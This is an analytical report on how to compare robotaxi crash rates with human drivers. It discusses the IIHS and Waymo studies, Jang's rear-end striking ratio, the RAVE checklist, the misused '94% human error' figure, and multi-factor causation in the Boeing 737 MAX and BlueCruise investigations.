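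Safeguards added later help show what was possible, but they don't prove that the earlier product was unreasonably designed. US courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make one. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that OpenAI's 2026 changes improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% in tests of one model, GPT-5.5 Instant. The tests don't show how many people the changes protected. Still, as with stronger checks on Tesla drivers, better results on the same conversations would suggest that the old design was part of the problem.

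## Comparing automated and human drivers on equal terms

Researchers count every crash that an automated vehicle was in, whoever caused it, and use police records to count human drivers' crashes the same way. This lets them avoid most disputes about responsibility.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. According to Waymo's safety data page, police nationwide recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts each of its own vehicles in a crash, so it should be compared with the human rate of 3.3. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 would be a quarter below that, but would look a third worse than human drivers if it were compared with 1.9.

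### The IIHS study of July 2026

Teoh and colleagues made this comparison for Waymo. They reduced 977 incidents in the federal record to 736 and judged 159 of those serious enough to compare with human crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles. For human drivers, they took about 900,000 vehicle involvements from police databases in California, Arizona and Texas. They divided these by the 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas, according to the Federal Highway Administration. They left freeways out of the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time.

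The hardest step was matching what the two sides report. Companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't call the police even when the law requires it. The researchers therefore asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each event if the car had lacked its "expensive automation sensors and prominent names printed on the sides". They always treated an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed the cases where those two disagreed.

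The result depends heavily on this test. The sample of 736 contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, and the human rate was 4.06 per million miles:

| Waymo crashes counted | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% more |
| "Yes" or "maybe" on the police test | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

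Without the test, robotaxis would appear to crash nearly twice as often as people, because the comparison would set scuffed bumpers against police-reported crashes. The researchers chose the middle row, which is less favourable to Waymo than counting only the clear cases. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, or 45%. Jang's language model accepted about a quarter more crashes than they did. If the same held for Waymo's driverless cars, their crash rate would still be about 61% below the human rate.

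Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal reports. They found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had marked "no", 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. They infer that their count of 159 is, if anything, too high. The percentages don't clearly support this, because the "no" group is so large that 16% of it is roughly 92 crashes. That brings the total with signs of police involvement to about 180, which is more than they counted. Police may have come to some of the 92 only because the car was a robotaxi, so the count isn't necessarily too low either.

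The reduction also differs between types of crash:

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo ÷ human (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Rear-end, striking | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Rear-end, struck | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
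| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

In the two rear-end rows, which cover crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and the smallest reduction in the interval is 63%. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so there may be no difference. The cyclist row shows a slightly higher rate for Waymo, but it is based on three crashes. Companies also had to report very slight contacts with cyclists, which people seldom report to the police.

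### Results by city

The overall figure combines four cities with very different results. The last column below allows for chance in Waymo's counts, assuming that crashes happen independently:

| | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer | 66% to 84% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer | 4% to 58% fewer |
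| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer | 37% to 89% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% more | 87% fewer to 274% more |

Austin is the only city where Waymo's rate was higher, and it gives almost no information. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had 1.9 crashes, and Waymo had 2. One crash fewer would have turned the result into a reduction of about half. (IIHS gave the Austin difference as 4% in its press release, apparently because it rounded at a different step.)

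The mix of cities explains almost none of the overall reduction. Waymo drove a third of its miles in San Francisco, where the human crash rate is lowest, while most of the human miles were in Phoenix and Los Angeles. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each city at that city's rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, compared with the published reduction of 68%.

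Differences between the cities are harder to interpret. Arizona's damage threshold for a police-reported crash was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which probably raises the human crash rate in Phoenix. The San Francisco area in the study includes Oakland and other places around the bay, although Waymo was driving mainly in the city itself. The federal mileage estimate for San Francisco also rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting. They found that the increase did not substantially alter their results.

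### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers have published similar comparisons as the company's mileage has grown. According to Jang, an early one covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human benchmarks. The next, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. It reported no type in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than people. According to Human Progress's summary, the largest reduction in injury crashes was 96%, at intersections, and injury crashes with pedestrians were 92% lower.

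The company now updates these figures on its website. They cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, in five areas and on surface streets only:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

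These figures include crashes regardless of fault. Waymo says it does not publish fault for these crashes because fault is a legal determination. Leaving fault out makes the comparison stronger than one based on at-fault crashes, since Waymo's staff cannot improve the figures by blaming other drivers.

The figures leave out some events. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, because police databases don't list vehicles that weren't touched. It also leaves out cars parked in valid spaces. Both exclusions apply equally to automated and human drivers. But a crash like the one on US 101, in which two other vehicles collided near a stopped Waymo, would not appear in these figures even if it happened on a city street. Waymo states elsewhere on the page that the analysis includes all crashes involving its driverless cars, which is true only if "involving" excludes these cases.

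The IIHS researchers are independent of Waymo, but they relied on the company's crash narratives and mileage. Waymo's employees carried out the company's own studies, which have been peer reviewed. Waymo also publishes its list of crashes, its mileage and the human benchmark data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. It uses police reports to decide which crashes count as causing serious injury. An omission from Waymo's reports to NHTSA could still affect both sets of studies, though a crash that sent someone to hospital would be hard to hide.

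### What can still distort the comparison

Lin and colleagues point out that dividing by mileage isn't enough to make a comparison valid. The human benchmark also has to cover similar roads, places and conditions, and include the same kinds of crash.

Unreported crashes make human drivers look safer than they are. The US government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Teoh and colleagues addressed this with their reasonable-person test, while Waymo raises the human injury rate to include the missing crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction uses a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

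Readers can easily correct for unreported crashes twice. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* suggested that robotaxis are probably safer than Waymo's figures imply because people fail to report so many crashes. That may be right for the airbag and serious-injury figures, which are not adjusted for underreporting, but the 82% reduction in injury crashes already includes that adjustment.

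Place matters even more than reporting, at least in San Francisco. Crash rates vary between parts of a city, so Waymo weights the human benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most. The effect is clear when its benchmarks are set beside the human injury rates in the IIHS study:

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
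|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers and the IIHS rate agree closely once both allow for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times the corrected IIHS rate. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, but the reduction would be 64% against the corrected IIHS rate.

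Waymo's figure is probably closer to the truth for its own service, because the IIHS rate includes quieter suburbs. But the choice of map matters so much here that independent researchers should check it, using the mileage and crash counts Waymo publishes for each small area. Until someone does, the results for Phoenix and Los Angeles deserve more confidence than the one for San Francisco.

Both studies only partly control for road type and time of day. They exclude freeways, but the remaining roads still differ. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. No one has data on human mileage by speed limit, so the researchers could not calculate a separate crash rate for each limit. Slow city streets might have more crashes per mile than wide suburban roads, but less serious ones.

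A larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark (41%, compared with 27% for human drivers), possibly because robotaxis do more of their driving at night. Since human crash rates are higher late at night, a comparison with all-day human driving may be unfair to Waymo. Waymo has not adjusted for this because its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

Empty vehicles lower injury figures because fewer people are there to be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Only 6 of those 31 involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. Counting possible injuries for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo had 75% fewer injury crashes. If its empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as its occupied ones, the reduction would have been about 66%, so empty cars explain some of the difference but not most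 of it. Waymo's airbag figures support this, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question being asked. Having no driver to injure is a real benefit for each mile a car drives, but a robotaxi also has to drive between passengers. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If the same were true everywhere, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become about 1.3 for every million miles driven with a passenger. That is still 64% below the human benchmark, though the comparison is rough because human taxis also drive without passengers.

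Fleet operators have policies of towing cars that a person could have driven away, which distorts any comparison that treats a tow as a sign of severity. Teoh and colleagues considered the likely reason for each tow instead of counting all of them. Jang found that when any tow made a crash count as severe, crashes in which a vehicle was reversing made up about ten times as large a share of automated cars' crashes as of human drivers'. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, no reversing crashes remained in the automated group.

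The human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. It is the right benchmark for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced current driving, but it doesn't show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver. If such drivers had 30% fewer crashes than average, for example, Waymo's advantage in the IIHS study would shrink from 68% to 55%. The real adjustment is unknown because nobody records how many miles people drive while drunk or looking at a phone. Simulated reference drivers can be compared with the cars in individual emergencies, but they don't provide a crash rate.

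### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) is an attempt by researchers to agree on how to handle these problems. It gives fifteen recommendations for studies that compare the crashes of automated vehicles with a human benchmark. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. According to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024), the checklist grew out of a two-day meeting in January 2024 between researchers from universities, insurers and the automated vehicle industry. Waymo says the checklist is becoming an international standard.

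The checklist's central advice is to compare crashes of the same kind, over miles driven in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same conditions. Where companies and people report crashes differently, researchers should reconcile the difference. The IIHS researchers cite the checklist for their decision to include the "maybe" cases in Waymo's total, which went against Waymo.

The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because equal gaps in miles per crash can hide unequal improvements. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a human benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. The same objection applies to miles per disengagement.

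The advice on transparency may be the most useful part, because many of the distortions have no perfect solution. A reader can accept an imperfect adjustment if the researchers state it and publish the data needed to change it. Waymo has published an assessment of its own study against the checklist. But a researcher can follow all fifteen recommendations and still lack necessary data, such as how many miles people drive on wet streets at midnight.

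The main studies are also less independent of each other than their agreement may suggest. Teoh and Kidd of IIHS, Kusano and Scanlon of Waymo, and an employee of Cruise all helped write the checklist. It is reasonable for the people who know the data best to agree on a method, but if they all overlooked the same problem, the IIHS and Waymo results could agree and both be wrong. A method with different assumptions would be a better check.

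### A comparison without mileage

Traffic researchers often don't know how far the drivers they study travel. In Spain, for example, no agency routinely measures the distance driven by different groups of drivers, according to *Driver Liability Assessment in Vehicle Collisions in Spain*. A method called quasi-induced exposure instead estimates how much each group drives from the crashes. It assumes that drivers who do nothing to cause a crash are hit more or less at random, so the number of times a group is hit shows how much it drives.

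The usual form of the method depends on fault. Researchers divide a group's share of at-fault drivers by its share of drivers who were not at fault, as *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* explains. If young drivers are 20% of those at fault and 10% of those not at fault, the ratio is 2, and they cause crashes twice as often as their driving would predict. Using this ratio for automated cars would bring back all the disputes about who was responsible. Jang avoids them by comparing striking and struck vehicles in rear-end crashes, a distinction that depends only on where the vehicles made contact.

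The mileage cancels out of the calculation. Suppose a fleet drives *M* miles, runs into the vehicle ahead *r* times per mile and gets hit from behind *c* times per mile. Then

striking crashes ÷ struck crashes = *rM* ÷ *cM* = *r* ÷ *c*

A fleet that drove half as far would have half as many crashes of each kind and the same ratio. *Syncope and subsequent traffic crash*, a medical study that uses a related method, illustrates this with two made-up populations, one of which drives half as far. The result is the same in both, as long as driving distance doesn't affect how likely people are to be responsible when they crash.

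For human drivers, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles in rear-end crashes is 1, because every such crash between two of them has one of each. This would be true however well or badly people drove. For any other group, a ratio of 0.5 means that the group runs into others half as often per mile as the average driver, provided that other drivers hit its vehicles as often per mile as they hit anyone else's.

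Jang applied this to driverless cars in federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. To leave out trivial contacts, the analysis covered only rear-end crashes with at least a minor injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. The human baseline came from the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes. The driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1.000 for human drivers.

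Several checks gave similar results. Under different severity thresholds for including crashes, the ratio ranged from 0.077 to 0.150. Excluding cars that the companies listed as having a remote operator gave a ratio of 0.114. Jang assigned the striking and struck roles using the fixed fields on where the vehicles made contact, not the companies' narratives. The IIHS counts for Waymo, 2 striking and 13 struck, give a ratio of 0.15, which is well within Jang's interval.

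### Does being struck depend only on exposure?

The method works only if an automated car gets hit from behind as often per mile as a human-driven one. Sudden braking would break this assumption, and the more crashes it caused, the safer the automated car would look. Suppose a fleet runs into others as often as human drivers do, but brakes for shadows and so gets hit twice as often. Its ratio would be 0.5, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it hits others half as often as human drivers do.

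In general, with both rates on the right measured relative to human drivers,

measured ratio = rate of striking others ÷ rate of being struck

If automated cars struck other vehicles as often as human drivers do, a ratio of 0.121 would mean that other vehicles hit them from behind about eight times as often as they hit human drivers. At the top of Jang's interval, it would still be more than four times as often. Needless braking by automated cars could exaggerate their advantage, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

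Waymo's published mileage allows a direct test. In the IIHS data, its cars were the striking vehicle at 0.09 times the human rate per mile and the struck vehicle at 0.60 times the human rate. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.15, which makes Waymo look somewhat worse than the mileage-based 0.09. The bias in that sample therefore ran against Waymo, because its cars were struck less often than human-driven ones. The interval around 0.60 just includes 1, so the uncertainty is large, but there is no sign that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars unusually often.

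Waymo's newer figures are closer to what the method assumes. At the human benchmark rate, its cars would have been in 169 front-to-rear crashes with injuries by June 2026. They were in 88, or 48% fewer. The human driver would have been struck from behind in about half of the 169, or roughly 85. If Waymo's cars seldom hit the vehicle ahead, as the IIHS study found, they were struck from behind in about 80 of their 88 crashes. By this estimate, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars and injured someone almost as often as they did with human-driven cars. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human benchmark, mainly because other types of injury crash are so much rarer for Waymo's cars.

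Jang had no mileage and looked for signs of unusual stopping instead:

| Share stationary at impact | Automated cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 52% | 65% |
| Crashes between vehicles going straight on crossing roads | 20% | 0.4% |
| Sideswipes in the same direction | 65% | 6% |
| One vehicle turning into the other's path | 42% | 5% |

In most types of crash, automated cars were stationary far more often than human-driven cars. Rear-end crashes were the exception, and Jang concludes that the data do not show the bias there.

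A car that brakes hard for no reason may still be rolling when the vehicle behind hits it, and the table would count it as moving. Sudden braking could therefore lower the share of stationary cars in rear-end crashes, and Jang found a difference in that direction. Ordinary explanations are just as plausible, but the test can detect only cars that stop too long, not cars that slow too sharply. A better test would use each car's deceleration in the seconds before the crash and its distance from the vehicle behind. Companies have these data, but the federal crash reports don't include them.

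The other rows suggest that the method should not be used more widely. An automated car may have stopped to avoid a crash that then happened anyway, or it may have stopped where no other driver expected it to. If the second explanation is common, being struck in a sideswipe or at an intersection depends on more than exposure.

A low striking ratio or a low overall crash rate is an average, so it can also hide a defect that appears only in certain situations. The braking faults behind the Cruise and Zoox recalls, for example, mainly affected people approaching quickly from behind.

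### Which types of crash differ

Jang also compared the mix of crash types, another question that needs no mileage. A language model sorted 828 incidents into the categories of the national sample, and Jang compared the driverless ones with human crashes under several rules for severity and towing. Two differences appeared under every rule:

| Type of crash | Share among driverless cars ÷ share among human drivers |
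|---|---|
| One vehicle turns across another's path | 0.23 to 0.46 |
| Single vehicle | 0.19 to 0.56 |

A typical example of the first is a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. The second includes running off the road or hitting a pole.

The single-vehicle result is firmer than the result for turns across another vehicle's path. When Jang checked the model's answers against the fixed fields, the model had found all 59 single-vehicle crashes and wrongly included a few others. Correcting those errors would make the single-vehicle share among automated cars even smaller. The fixed fields can't directly show whether a vehicle turned across another's path, so Jang used indirect checks. The difference would disappear only if the model had missed more than half of these crashes. Counting every recorded left turn or U-turn as a turn across another vehicle's path still left automated cars with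 a smaller share in most comparisons. But the difference disappeared when Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which automated cars drive.

Both findings fit Waymo's mileage-based results, in which injury crashes at intersections fell by 96% and single-vehicle injury crashes fell by 97%. The shares alone could not establish these reductions, because single-vehicle crashes would also make up a small share if a fleet had more crashes of every other type.

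Comparisons of how often crashes cause injuries also need care, because some automated cars are empty. In Jang's severity comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among automated cars with someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Even the occupied cars are not a perfect match, because trips with passengers may follow different routes, at different times, from trips to a depot.

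### What each comparison can answer, and for whom

The studies answer different questions, and most of the evidence concerns one company:

| Comparison | Question | Operators covered |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Per mile, how often are the cars in crashes that people would report to the police? | Waymo |
| Waymo's benchmarks | Per mile, how often are they in crashes that injure someone or deploy an airbag? | Waymo |
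| Jang's striking ratio | In rear-end crashes, how often do they hit others compared with how often others hit them? | All that file federal reports, but mostly Waymo |
| Jang's crash mix | Which types make up more or less of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes? | The same |

Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison, and most of the others probably involved Cruise, which has closed. Without Waymo, the striking ratio is 0.143, but the interval is wide, from 0 to 0.45. This suggests that the other companies' cars, as a group, also hit others less often than human drivers do, if the assumption about exposure holds for them. The combined ratio is weak evidence about any single company's cars.

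Calculating a crash rate requires knowing the miles driven, and IIHS says that Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless miles. Of the 159 crashes that passed the police test, 70 involved Cruise, Zoox and other companies, and Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for any of those companies. Mileage is also missing for Tesla's robotaxis, which began service after the study period. The federal data therefore cannot show whether Zoox or Tesla vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers.

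State records can sometimes supply the missing mileage. For their San Francisco comparison, Chen and Shladover used mileage that companies had reported to California's regulators. In their small samples, driverless Waymo cars had fewer crashes per mile than Uber drivers, while Cruise's had more. California's new mileage reports should let researchers repeat this comparison for any company that operates there. For a company that operates only in Texas, researchers would still depend on whatever mileage it chose to release.

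## Recording several causes and testing how much the coding matters

Counting every crash avoids arguments about responsibility, but it doesn't show what to fix. That requires recording causes, and a record that allows only one cause per crash is easy to misread. The best-known misreading is the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes, which officials and companies have often used to promote self-driving cars.

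### Where the 94% comes from

The figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), which summarizes a survey from 2005 to 2007. Researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, which the agency weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash they normally named one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest.

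The critical reason is often the last failure in the chain of events, and the driver is usually the last to act. Suppose a city builds a junction where drivers can't see oncoming traffic until they have started to turn. Even if many crashes happen there, each will look like a driver misjudging a gap. Road design was the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. NHTSA warned that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", or as a finding of fault.

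The survey's researchers also looked at the vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily have missed a hidden defect. One person nevertheless attached the summary to testimony for Maine's legislature as evidence that vehicle inspections don't make roads safer. The survey also covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed a tow (Mueller, 2022, *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*). It therefore missed the early hours, when more drivers are drunk or exhausted.

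NHTSA's website nevertheless stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", in a section on the promise of automated vehicles. In January 2022, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called this dangerous because it "relieves everybody else of responsibility", according to TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. She meant the people who design roads, build cars and write the rules. NHTSA removed the figure within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

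The law professor Bryant Walker Smith had made the point more carefully in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* (2013), where he wrote that human error causes about 90% of crashes "at least in part" and that automation shifts some of the error from the driver to the designer.

### How many crashes automation would prevent

Replacing human drivers would prevent 94% of crashes only if the replacement made none of their mistakes and no new ones. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, used the same survey but recorded every driver-related factor in each crash, not just the last one. They assumed that automated cars would see better than people and never be drunk, ill or asleep, but would otherwise make the same choices.

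Crashes involving only errors of perception made up 23% of the total, and crashes with an incapacitated driver another 10%. The remaining 67% could still happen even if those were prevented. Many of them involved poor decisions such as speeding (41% of all crashes), clumsy control of the car (23%) or wrong predictions about other people (17%). These figures add up to more than 67% because some crashes had several factors, which a field that allows only one cause could not have recorded.

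Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, an industry group, objected that automated cars would also obey the law. Fudzilla reported that the group used the study's figures to calculate that 72% of crashes were avoidable if speeding and traffic violations counted too. This is probably too high, since a speeding driver may also have made another mistake that would have caused the crash anyway. But the objection is reasonable, and IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) allows for it by saying that designers could prevent more crashes if they put safety ahead of passengers' preferences.

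An analyst can therefore get 94%, 72% or 33% from the same survey, depending on what they assume about the automated system that replaces the driver. IIHS later measured a 68% reduction for Waymo, about twice the lowest of these figures. The two aren't directly comparable, because the survey covered more serious crashes and the 33% assumes that every vehicle is automated. Still, the difference suggests that Waymo's cars avoid many bad decisions as well as lapses of attention.

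### Probable causes and contributing factors

Accident investigators leave room for more than one cause. The NTSB names a probable cause and then lists contributing factors. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) does this for the two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system:

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver did not respond to a stationary car, because of distraction and overreliance on the automation | The driver did not respond to stationary cars, because of alcohol, probable phone use, and overreliance on and misuse of the automation |
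| Contributing: driver | None listed | Driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone |
| Contributing: system | It could not detect and respond to the stationary car | Ford's design permitted excessive speed |
| Contributing: others | The other car had stopped in the middle lane, possibly because its driver was drunk | None listed |

A database with one field for cause would record "driver" for both crashes, but all six of the board's new recommendations went to Ford, NHTSA or the Department of Transportation. The board found, for example, that a brief glance at the road reset Ford's distraction timer, and that the system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight. Fixing these problems could help every later driver who gets distracted.

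Theories from safety research support this approach. The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and argued that an accident happens when the holes line up. Uber created such a hole when it cut its test crew from two people to one, months before the safety driver in Tempe looked at a phone. Sidney Dekker treats "human error" as the start of an investigation, which should find out why the action made sense to the person at the time. It may have made sense to Tesla drivers whose cars gave them no warning.

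The engineer Nancy Leveson is more critical of describing accidents as chains of events, because an investigator has to choose where the chain begins. She also points out that accidents can happen when every component works as specified. The consumer heart monitor that gave normal readings to people having heart attacks is arguably such a case. Leveson asks who or what was supposed to keep the system within safe limits and why that control was inadequate, rather than which part broke.

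### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, supports both obvious explanations, pilot error and faulty design.

A sensor on the left side of the plane read about 21 degrees too high, which made the plane seem close to stalling. In response, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain kept countering it, but then handed control to the first officer without explaining the need to keep countering it. The first officer did not correct enough, and the plane dived. Trainers had noticed weaknesses in the crew's flying and communication before the flight.

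However, Boeing's manuals and training materials did not mention MCAS. On planes without an optional display, pilots also got no message when the two sensors disagreed. A different crew had met the same fault in the same plane on its previous flight and reached Jakarta. An engineer had told that crew about recent repairs to the sensor, and KNKT thinks knowing this may have helped them, so their flight doesn't necessarily show that better pilots would have coped. Their captain then left the most serious warnings out of the flight report.

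Each of these problems called for a different remedy:

| Problem | Later change |
|---|---|
| MCAS acted on one sensor and could push the nose down repeatedly | Boeing redesigned it to compare two sensors and act only once per event |
| Pilots did not know about MCAS or the sensor disagreement | Boeing began revising its manuals and training, and adding the alert to every plane |
| Maintenance staff fitted a misaligned sensor | Lion Air's maintenance company tested the sensors on its other 737 MAX planes |
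| The previous crew left out important warnings | Lion Air told pilots to describe faults in detail |
| The captain did not explain the problem when handing over | Lion Air revised its handover procedure |

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Their chief said the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent (Karmini and Mason, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*).

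The pilots' errors and the design fault were also connected. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly if the software misbehaved. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that Boeing consider how all the cockpit alarms might affect that response. If a design is safe only when people react in a certain way, an analyst can't judge the people without asking whether it was realistic to expect that reaction.

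Eight days after the crash, Boeing took its first public measure, issuing a bulletin that emphasised an existing checklist for pilots. It began work on new software that month but had not finished it when a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019.

Investigators disagreed about that crash. Werfelman (2023), in *Uncommanded Inputs*, reports that Ethiopia's investigation bureau gave the software's nose-down commands as the probable cause. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* notes that the NTSB contested the report two days after its release. France's investigation agency, the BEA, lists "inappropriate crew actions" (translated from French) alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, said that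 concentrating on Boeing meant missing lessons about why the crew had not taken effective action, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. Listing only the system as the cause can therefore leave a record as incomplete as listing only the human.

### Accountability

A long list of causes can make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a manufacturer, an airline, a maintenance company and two pilots all appear on it, each can blame the others. A list can also grow until it means very little. Streetsblog told Homendy that some safety advocates blame humans for 100% of crashes, because engineers and policymakers are human too, while others say 0%, because the problems are systemic.

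Like the NTSB, KNKT does not assign blame, and it warns that using its reports for anything but safety may be misleading. A database could go further by recording, for each factor, who controlled it, what the evidence is, and whether removing it would probably have prevented the harm, with legal fault in a separate field. This could make accountability clearer than recording a single cause. For the San Antonio crash, for example, listing Ford's distraction timer alongside "driver distraction" would give Ford something to answer for.

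### Measuring disagreement between coders

Even with better fields, coders will disagree about what to enter. To measure how much, researchers can have at least two people code every incident separately before they discuss it. The coders should not know which company was involved, because the operator's name swayed the language model in Jang's test and might also sway people who have read the headlines about Cruise. Ideally, coders would also judge human drivers' crashes in the same set, without knowing which cars were automated, although details such as an empty driver's seat would often reveal this.

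The percentage of answers on which two coders agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

where *p* is the proportion of cases on which the coders agree and *c* is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose that two coders each name the automated car as the primary contributor in 10% of 736 crashes, and that they agree on 92% of all the crashes. By chance alone they would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or 0.56, which is only moderate. Between them, they would have blamed the automated car for about 103 crashes but agreed on only 44 of those.

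In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues did not report how often they disagreed with each other or say that they hid the companies' names. They allowed "maybe" as an answer, which lets readers calculate a range. Of the 736 crashes, they coded the automated vehicle as the primary contributor in 52, as a possible one in 25 and as not the primary contributor in 657, with 2 unknown. Its share is 7.1% (52 ÷ 736) without the possible cases and 10.5% (77 ÷ 736) with them.

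| Crashes | Total | Yes | Maybe | Share attributed to the automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 736 | 52 | 25 | 7.1% to 10.5% |
| Possibly police-reportable | 159 | 14 | 9 | 8.8% to 14.5% |
| Of these, driverless Waymo | 64 | 5 | 5 | 7.8% to 15.6% |
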